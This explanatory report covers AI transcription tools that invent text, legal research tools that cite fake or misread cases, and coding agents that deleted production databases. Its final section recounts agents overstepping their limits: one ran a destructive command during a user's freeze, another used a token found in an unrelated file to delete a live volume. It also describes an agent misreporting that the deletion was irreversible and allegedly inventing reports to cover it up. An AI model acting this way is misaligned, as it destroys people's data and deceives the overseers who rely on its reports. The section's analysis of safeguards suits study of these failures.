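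OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet, as Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. The software cuts a recording into 30-second pieces and turns each piece into a chart of how strong the sound is at each pitch from moment to moment. One half of the model, the encoder, converts the chart into numbers that summarise the sound. The other half, the decoder, writes the transcript one fragment (*w*) at a time, using both the sound and the fragments it has already written:

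P(transcript | sound) = P(w₁ | sound) × P(w₂ | w₁, sound) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, sound) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The decoder is therefore a language model, like the one behind a chatbot, that also receives sound. Clear speech nearly determines each fragment. Silence, a cough or a half-finished word barely narrows the choice, so the probabilities are close to those of ordinary written text, and the decoder adds a plausible continuation. Each invented fragment influences the next, so one error can lead to a fluent invented sentence. The designers intended some of this reliance on earlier text, since they trained the decoder to use it to resolve unclear audio.

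Whisper's developers included some audio without speech in its training so that it would learn to output a marker when nobody was talking. But when they inspected the transcripts from the internet, they found many that were incomplete or poorly aligned with the audio. For example, a caption thanking viewers over closing music would teach the model to write thanks when it receives music. Training can also reward a model for guessing rather than leaving a blank. Early versions of Whisper guessed speakers' names, almost always wrongly, because many transcripts included names that the audio didn't reveal. The developers fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without names.

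### Invented text in 13,140 recordings

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large outside measurement of the problem. The researchers used interviews in which 437 people in the United States did tasks such as describing pictures or retelling fairy tales. Some of them had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes speech slow and broken. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They then checked by hand the segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said, and confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total.

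Whisper added "so he killed a number of people" to one speaker's account of a boy with an umbrella. Across two runs, it produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of them harmful. Some of the harmful transcripts described violence or sexual acts, others gave people false names, relatives or illnesses, and others made the speaker sound like a broadcaster thanking an audience. Much of the rest was harmless repetition.

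Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the comparison group. Pauses probably explain part of the difference, because 41% of the audio from people with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the comparison group. In the researchers' regression, that much additional silence raises the odds of invented text by about 28%. Within each group, though, the recordings that led to invented text contained only slightly more silence than the others.

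The 1.4% is probably an undercount, since the method misses any invention that came out the same both times. It is also a rate for clips that average ten seconds. If a 15-minute appointment consisted of 90 such clips, each with the same independent chance of an invention, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁹⁰ ≈ 72%

This helps to reconcile the study with much more alarming reports. In *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, an Associated Press investigation, Burke and Schellmann (2024) interviewed a University of Michigan researcher who had found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings he inspected. (Schellmann was also a co-author of *Careless Whisper*.)

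Word error rate, the usual score for speech recognition, doesn't distinguish invented sentences from misheard words. It adds up the wrong, missing and extra words and divides by the number of words spoken. An invented ten-word sentence in a 2,000-word appointment therefore raises it by half a percentage point, as much as ten scattered misheard words. A reader can work out that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", as Koenecke and colleagues point out, but an invented sentence offers no such clue.

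### What newer speech models fixed

When the researchers reran the 187 segments in December 2023, Whisper still invented text in only 12. Chance can't explain the drop, because 125 of the segments had produced inventions in both spring runs. The researchers credited updates OpenAI had made in November. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing comparable on the same segments, but the comparison favours them because the researchers had chosen segments where Whisper failed, which would not reveal where the other systems fail. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified Whisper that produced no harmful inventions on the study's recordings but got stuck repeating itself on ten.

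Tests on audio without speech are stricter, because any text the software writes is invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that large-v3, the version OpenAI released in November 2023, produced text for 40.3% of such inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 87% for the same version on a different test in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). They cut this to 27% by adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran, which made it slightly less accurate on real speech. The faults can also spread to other products, because developers have trained newer speech models on Whisper's transcripts, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes.

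Aparin and colleagues could also tell from the encoder's signals which inputs would lead the model to invent text. The model therefore contains information that its decoder doesn't use properly. Under Leike's definition, a system is misaligned if it does a task less well than it could, so some of the inventions might count as misalignment. But they serve no discernible aim, so "competence failure" describes them better.

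### A medical tool without its recordings

OpenAI advised against using Whisper to make decisions where errors could have serious consequences. But by October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. Burke and Schellmann reported that the tool had transcribed about seven million medical visits and that it erased the original audio, for what Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

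If a note says that a patient denied having chest pain, a reviewer with the audio can check in a minute whether the patient said so. Without the audio, the only evidence is what the doctor and patient remember, and after a few weeks of other appointments the doctor may remember only what the note says. Nobody can calculate an error rate from notes without audio either, so few known inventions across seven million visits could mean that the tool rarely invents sentences or that its inventions go undetected.

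Nabla responded that its product was no longer plain Whisper. In *How Nabla uses Whisper*, Raison and Humeau write that the company had retrained the model on 7,000 hours of annotated medical audio, and that a second system split each draft note into single facts and kept only those it could confirm from the transcript and the patient's other information. Doctors then reviewed the note while they still remembered the visit. The company argued that storing every recording would raise more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, but a clinician could keep the audio of a particular visit if the employer's policy allowed it and the patient agreed. Nabla had by then processed nine million visits, and said that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue. In *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, Nabla (2024) added that its model had invented nothing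 on the 187 segments from Koenecke's study.

The retrained model may well be much better than the original, but this evidence is weak. Whisper had failed on only 12 of those segments ten months earlier, and they came from research interviews, which are unlike medical appointments. The fact-checking step compares the note with the transcript, so a sentence that the speech model invented would pass as confirmed. Users can only report the errors they notice. The privacy argument is serious, but reviewers could have compared the notes with a random sample of the recordings that patients agreed to keep and published the error rate, while the company went on deleting the rest.

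### Ontario's twenty approved scribes

Nabla's product is an AI scribe, software that records an appointment and drafts the doctor's note. A speech model transcribes the recording, and a language model then condenses the transcript. This second step can introduce errors even if the transcript is perfect.

Ontario tested AI scribes from every vendor on the same two simulated appointments, and medical professionals judged the notes. The province then approved 20 vendors, whose products doctors could buy starting in April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the evaluators' comments and found that nine of the 20 approved scribes had invented content, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses" that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed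 key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

Two appointments are too few to estimate an error rate, and a single awkward drug name could account for many of the 12 mistakes. But the conditions favoured the vendors, who produced their notes out of the evaluators' sight and could have run the recordings several times. The province gave accuracy only 4% of the points, against 30% for having a presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still win approval.

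The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that doctors make the final decisions about prescriptions, according to CP24 (2026). But the scribes did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note. Will Falk, a consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that better AI had appeared since the tests.

### The same errors in 2026

Products from the summer of 2026 still made the kinds of mistake found in Ontario. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Most were recordings, including 57 with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote the rest. An AI model searched the resulting 565 notes and proposed 5,898 errors that seemed important. Two models then tried to refute each one, with a third to settle disagreements, and 618 remained. Because several searches could find the same error,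 the researchers estimate that these represent about 265 distinct errors. In all, 31% of the notes contained at least one of these errors.

| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible | An aspirin allergy, in a case of chest pain |
| The patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day |
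| A heart tracing still has to be arranged | A heart tracing done that day |
| The doctor, on the telephone, cannot examine a rash | A physical examination describing the rash |
| The doctor suspects gastroenteritis | No diagnosis |

The products had no patient records to draw on, which made some inventions more likely than they would be in a clinic. Excluding the made-up identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 25%. The share depends far more on how strict the reviewers are, and it ranged from 28% to 97% across the standards the researchers tried. When they told the reviewing model to be lenient, it accepted 79% of a sample of proposed errors instead of 9%. Two clinicians upheld 32 of 33 errors sampled from the strict count, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine. Either the strict count is too low or clinicians tend to agree with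 whatever a reviewer flags.

Doctors also make mistakes in their notes. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of the notes its AI wrote and 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reviews a comparison between AI and human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The AI's notes were about as good as the human scribes' for adults but worse for children.

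Some errors are easy to catch. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors working in Dutch report that their scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch for "plant care". Nifedipine wrongly added to a medication list is harder to notice because it looks like any other entry. Omissions are harder still, because nothing in the note gives the reader a reason to doubt it. A check like Nabla's, which tests the facts a note contains, cannot find a missing one. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in Fox and colleagues' count and between 54% and 86% in four earlier audits by human reviewers. The reviewers' standards may explain as much of this variation as the products do.

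### Twenty-three seconds a note

Doctors put up with these errors partly because scribes relieve them of typing, though the benefit is modest. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which 238 physicians used Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no scribe for two months. Nabla reduced the time spent on each note by 9.5% relative to the group without a scribe, while DAX made no significant difference. Both seemed to ease burnout. Physicians said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and they reported one case of mild harm to a patient. The most common inaccuracies were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

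Other studies found somewhat larger savings. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* describes a study that compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,772 who did not. It found that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation in an eight-hour day. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that scribes saved about 22 minutes a day in a randomized trial in Wisconsin, with no loss of note quality.

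These savings depend on how carefully doctors read the drafts. At UCLA, Nabla's users cut 41 seconds from the average note. Physicians without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, which leaves a net gain of 23 seconds. If the users had spent another 30 seconds checking each note for omissions, the gain would have disappeared.

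## Legal research tools that invented or misread cases

Readers can check a legal citation by looking up the decision. Even so, lawyers have filed hundreds of documents citing decisions that no court ever issued.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers did their research with ChatGPT because, they said, their legal database subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, when the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In a June 2023 ruling quoted by Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against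 Real Court Records*, Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the fakes instead of correcting them.

### More than 2,300 court decisions

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began his database in April 2025 to find out whether invented material was a problem for courts. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. A case generally qualifies if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, whether or not it punished anyone. The database therefore omits false citations that no court noticed.

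Most of the people caught had no lawyer. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries, including 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The number of cases per quarter worldwide may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. The decline is probably smaller than it looks, because he keeps finding older cases. His database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 cases from the latest total leaves 944 earlier ones, so he must have added more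 than 200 of those since. The figures for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

Charlotin says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may be right, given how many lawyers use AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, students who work at law firms over the summer, said they used it at work. But nobody knows how many court filings AI helped to write, so the database can't provide a failure rate.

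Large firms have made these mistakes too. On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, raised the errors, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to the judge nine days after filing the motion.

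### Why vendors added a search step

A typical American case citation is "*Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure, Inc.*, 862 F. Supp. 632 (D. Mass. 1994)". It refers to page 632 of volume 862 of a series of federal court decisions, and gives the court and the year. Language models are trained on many citations in this format. A model can often reproduce the citation of a famous case, because the training text repeats it. For an obscure case, little in the training text determines the numbers, so the model fills the format with plausible names, volume and page numbers, and the invented citation looks just like a real one.

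Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, cite earlier research in which general-purpose models gave false answers to between 58% and 82% of legal questions. Companies that sell legal databases offered retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy. The software converts the user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with similar lists for passages in a library of cases and statutes, and picks the closest matches. A language model then uses those passages to answer the question. New York City had tried a similar approach with its business web pages.

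LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Retrieval makes it much harder to cite a case that doesn't exist, since the software can link only to documents in its library. But it doesn't guarantee that the document is relevant, that it is still good law or that the model describes it correctly.

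When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a different judge. A human librarian would have said that there was no such judge. Magesh and colleagues think the search step matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther.

### Real cases that do not support the point

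A lawyer could catch the fake decisions in *Mata* just by looking them up. Westlaw's AI tool made a different kind of mistake with *Robers v. United States*, a real Supreme Court decision about a fraudulent loan. The tool cited the case as holding that when a lender receives the collateral for such a loan, part of the loan money has been returned. The Court had held the opposite. A lawyer who looked up the citation would find a real case on the right subject, and would have to read it to discover the mistake.

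Court decisions are easy to misread because judges usually set out the losing side's arguments, and often a lower court's ruling, before giving their own conclusion. A passage that states the losing argument can match a question as closely as the passage that rejects it. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a trial court found that a ban on running a grocery store in a certain building was unenforceable. A California appeal court reversed that finding, but Westlaw's tool reported the trial court's finding as the outcome. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, citing the decision that had struck it down. Westlaw's tool also reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do.

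Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. They also found that Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. They suspect that the software removed citations to cases marked as bad law after the model had written the sentence. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers removed the citation that would have led them to the error.

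### What the Stanford test measured

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the first systematic test of these products. They assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before testing, so they couldn't later choose the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal questions, some from bar exam preparation material, and 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise, to see whether the tools would correct it.

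The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support its claims, which is broader than the usual meaning of invented text. An answer was accurate if it was correct and properly sourced, and incomplete if the tool refused or gave no source. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed on 85% of them.

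| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's overall rate of false answers only because it left so many questions without a full answer.

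LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, answering without retrieving documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. That suggests retrieval helped, but the comparison put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. To get answers they could compare with those of the legal tools, the researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discouraged it from admitting doubt.

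Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more room for a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words at the same error rate per word, its 21% would have risen to:

1 − (1 − 0.21)^(350/219) ≈ 31%

Length would then explain a little under half of the gap between the two products. Much of the rest may come from how the tools handled the documents they found. Magesh and colleagues traced 47% of Lexis+ AI's false answers at least partly to poor searching, but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's false answers, often after its search had found useful documents. Better searching would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

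The test cannot show whether the tools did worse than a junior lawyer would have, because no lawyers answered the same questions. The researchers also chose hard questions and did not present their figures as the error rate in everyday use.

### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, which covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool. Practical Law is a collection of guides and checklists. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reports that a spokesperson said researching cases and statutes with it "is not its intended use". The complaint was reasonable as it applied to the comparison with Lexis+ AI, although the company had marketed Practical Law for general legal research. The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times. The company then granted access,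 and the tool hallucinated almost twice as often as Lexis+ AI, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024).

Thomson Reuters answered that the tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests, "based on how our customers use it". Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reports that two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Both figures could be right, because customers may ask easier questions than the researchers did, and the company's graders may have forgiven a minor false statement in an otherwise useful answer. But outsiders can't tell without seeing the questions and grades, and Magesh and colleagues found that legal AI companies published no benchmark results.

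When LexisNexis released a new version of its product in 2024, it narrowed its promise to linked citations free of hallucination, and said it was not promising perfection. A citation to *Luther v. Locke* would meet that standard, because the link leads to a real case. But the product is meant to find law that supports the user's point, which a working link alone doesn't do.

### Newer products and newer cases

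In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still put the hallucination rate of legal research systems with retrieval at 17% to 33%, though those figures come from tests of software from the spring of 2024. Current rates are probably lower, since LLRX's review finds that models have improved fairly consistently with each generation.

Some court cases over AI errors involve products made for lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, decided by a federal appeals court in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. Vaquill reports that the court warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, only 117 name the AI tool. About half of those name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers. These numbers can't be used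 to rank the products, because nobody knows how much lawyers use each one.

The mix of errors may be changing too. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reports that invented citations were the most common error in the database up to December 2025, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations. If retrieval replaces invented cases with misread ones, judges and opponents will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, and the number of errors recorded in the database could fall faster than the number made.

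### Why a model guesses

A research tool could avoid many of these errors by saying that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that developers train and score models in ways that discourage this.

Kalai and colleagues first consider a model that has only learned to imitate text. Such a model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, from examples, but it can learn arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, only if they appear in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, many other birthdays probably never appear at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions the model will then get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The volume and page number of an obscure case are similarly arbitrary,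 since they can't be predicted from the parties' names.

The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even if the guess is almost certainly wrong. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four of them right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for responses such as "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit.

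They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a stated share *t* confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, each mistake subtracts three points, so the guessing model's score falls to 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, while the cautious model's score stays at 60.

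The argument shows what a model would do if its training rewarded only benchmark scores. But many developers also train models on ratings from people, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer confident answers. Changing the benchmarks would not remove this incentive to sound confident.

A threshold also works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can judge their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Recognising that a passage states the losing argument is harder. If Westlaw's model was 95% confident in its backwards account of *Robers*, it would have answered even at a threshold of 90%. The proposal therefore suits invented citations, where the model lacks the fact, better than misread cases,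 where it has the right document but misunderstands it.

Refusing to answer also makes a tool less useful. Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination isn't inevitable, because a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Few lawyers would pay for such a program. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the Stanford questions and still got nearly half of the others wrong.

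### Why lawyers did not catch the errors

American lawyers are responsible for what they sign, whichever tool produced it. Lawyers had heard plenty of warnings by 2026, and Sullivan & Cromwell had policies and training on using AI. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*, writes that nobody followed the policies in this case and that a second review also failed.

Time is part of the explanation. Suppose a brief has 30 citations, and a lawyer needs half a minute to confirm that a case exists but ten minutes to read enough to confirm what the court held. Confirming that all 30 cases exist takes 15 minutes. Confirming the holdings takes five hours, which may be more than the AI saved. Magesh and colleagues quote one law firm's finding that the need to verify answers made efficiency gains "difficult to measure".

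Checking a sample of citations is not very effective. If one of 30 citations is false, a lawyer who picks five at random has only a one-in-six chance of finding it. Otherwise, all five are sound, and the lawyer has more reason to trust the rest. A more accurate tool makes this worse, because a lawyer who has checked hundreds of good citations comes to see checking as a waste of time.

Finding invented material in a draft doesn't always lead people to read the next version more carefully. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk had caught invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it, believing it was accurate. It contained seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions or misrepresented them. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour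 course on using AI.

Other lawyers removed the visible errors from their filings but kept the false legal claims. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who took the quotation marks off invented quotations but left the claims they had supported. Vaquill reports that an Oregon court found lawyers had deleted fake cases from a filing while leaving the statements of law that depended on them. The court called this a coverup. Fluent text makes this easy because a paragraph still reads well without its source.

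These cases show how checking fails but not how often, because the database omits false citations that lawyers catch before filing. Controlled experiments on how lawyers check AI drafts would be better evidence, particularly if they compared invented cases with misread ones.

Software can do the easier part of checking citations. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers free tools that check AI's legal work against real court records, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. A tool that only confirms that a case exists would have caught all six fakes in *Mata*, but it would have passed *Robers*. To catch errors of that kind, courts still rely heavily on opposing lawyers to read the cases, and many people who represent themselves have far less time and training to do this than their opponents.

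## Coding agents that deleted live databases

Coding agents run commands themselves, and one command can delete a company's records in seconds. That leaves less time to catch a mistake than a lawyer has when checking a draft brief before filing it. Agents deleted records at two companies, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026.

### A model that runs commands

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean software that lets a language model choose its own tools and respond to what they return. Coding agents work in a loop. The user makes a request, such as fixing a broken search page. The program sends the request to the model with standing instructions and a list of tools, which usually includes a command line. The model writes a command, and the program runs it and adds the output to the text the model receives next. The model might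 read a file, change it, run the tests, see an error and try again, until it reports that it has finished.

The model only produces text, and the effect of that text depends on the permissions of the program that executes it. An agent often runs under its user's account, so it can read any file the user can, including files that contain passwords and tokens. A token is a string of characters that an online service accepts in place of a password. The service checks what the token allows but generally has no way to detect whether a person or an agent sent it. An instruction not to touch the live database is only part of the model's input, and the model may not follow it, but if the token lacks permission to delete, the deletion fails.

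Software teams normally keep their production system, which customers use, separate from the development or staging copies where they test changes. In both incidents, an agent doing development work reached production data.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from requests in plain English. He declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, repeated it eleven times in capital letters. Unknown to Lemkin, the agent could still change live data, because Replit then gave each application a single database for both testing and customers.

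During the freeze, the agent's queries to the database came back empty. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and run `npm run db:push` without permission, in a message quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. In many projects this command changes a database's structure to match the code and can delete tables. The production database lost 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

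The agent's account leaves the order of events unclear. If the database looked empty before the command, either something else had removed the data or the queries were faulty.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible because it had destroyed every version of the database. According to The Stack, Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and the rollback restored the data. The agent had no access to that documentation. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing reports and user data to cover up what it had done.

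Within three days, Masad announced that Replit would separate development and production databases and limit the agent to development by default. The agent would also get access to the documentation, and users would get a planning mode for discussing changes with the agent without making any. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy. A separate database would have protected Lemkin's records whatever the agent did, but it would not have enforced the freeze. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze either.

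### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working as an agent on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

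The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token and, in a file unrelated to its task, found one that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. The agent then sent Railway a one-line request to delete the volume, which held the production database. Railway's system carried out the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

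When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked.

Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

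Railway later recovered all the data. The company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard had always delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway applied the same delay to those requests and to backup deletions.

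Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers and that nothing warned him. Abdelwahab says PocketOS could have chosen a token limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the set-up page didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have saved the data. If PocketOS needed the token to manage the production site's domains, the token would have needed access to the production environment, and the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not which operations it permits.

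Two months earlier, another agent had deleted a production database at DataTalks.Club, along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff recovered the data from a snapshot they held internally. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) point out in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that in all three cases the instructions failed to stop the agent, and a layer it couldn't reach saved the data. In July 2026, however, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of it, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

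### Whether a confirmation step would have helped

In tests by Wang and colleagues, five models caused no harm when a simulated user had to confirm their actions and approved only what the task required. Real users are less careful. Anthropic found that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests. The website Hyrax describes a later Anthropic test in which people caught 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check caught 89% of the same commands.

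An ordinary request for permission might not have saved Lemkin's records, because he was a founder working without a developer and, after more than 100 hours of work, would have had to recognise that `npm run db:push` was dangerous.

People may pay more attention to larger decisions. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, though they may reject some plans because they prefer another approach. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a reply by text message. A prompt that appears only before an irreversible deletion would also be rare enough to stand out.

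Delaying deletions or keeping a separate backup protects data even if nobody notices the danger in time to stop the command. With a 48-hour delay, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion as soon as Crane discovered it. Kaya and colleagues tested backups by running a fixed set of 22 typical mistakes on four kinds of database, without any AI model. The minimum backup each vendor recommends was enough to recover every lost record that the researchers were tracking.

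### Mistake or disobedience

The argument that the Replit agent failed through inability rests partly on the shared database. Lemkin hadn't realised that development and production used the same data, and the agent may not have had that information either. It may also have lost the freeze instruction, since instructions can drop out of the summaries that models work from on long tasks. Wang and colleagues describe an email assistant that lost an instruction to only suggest deletions, and then deleted more than 200 messages.

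The argument for misalignment is that a freeze forbids changes to test data too, so mistaking the live database for a test one would not excuse the agent. If the warnings were still in the text it received, the agent needed no skill to comply, because it only had to do nothing.

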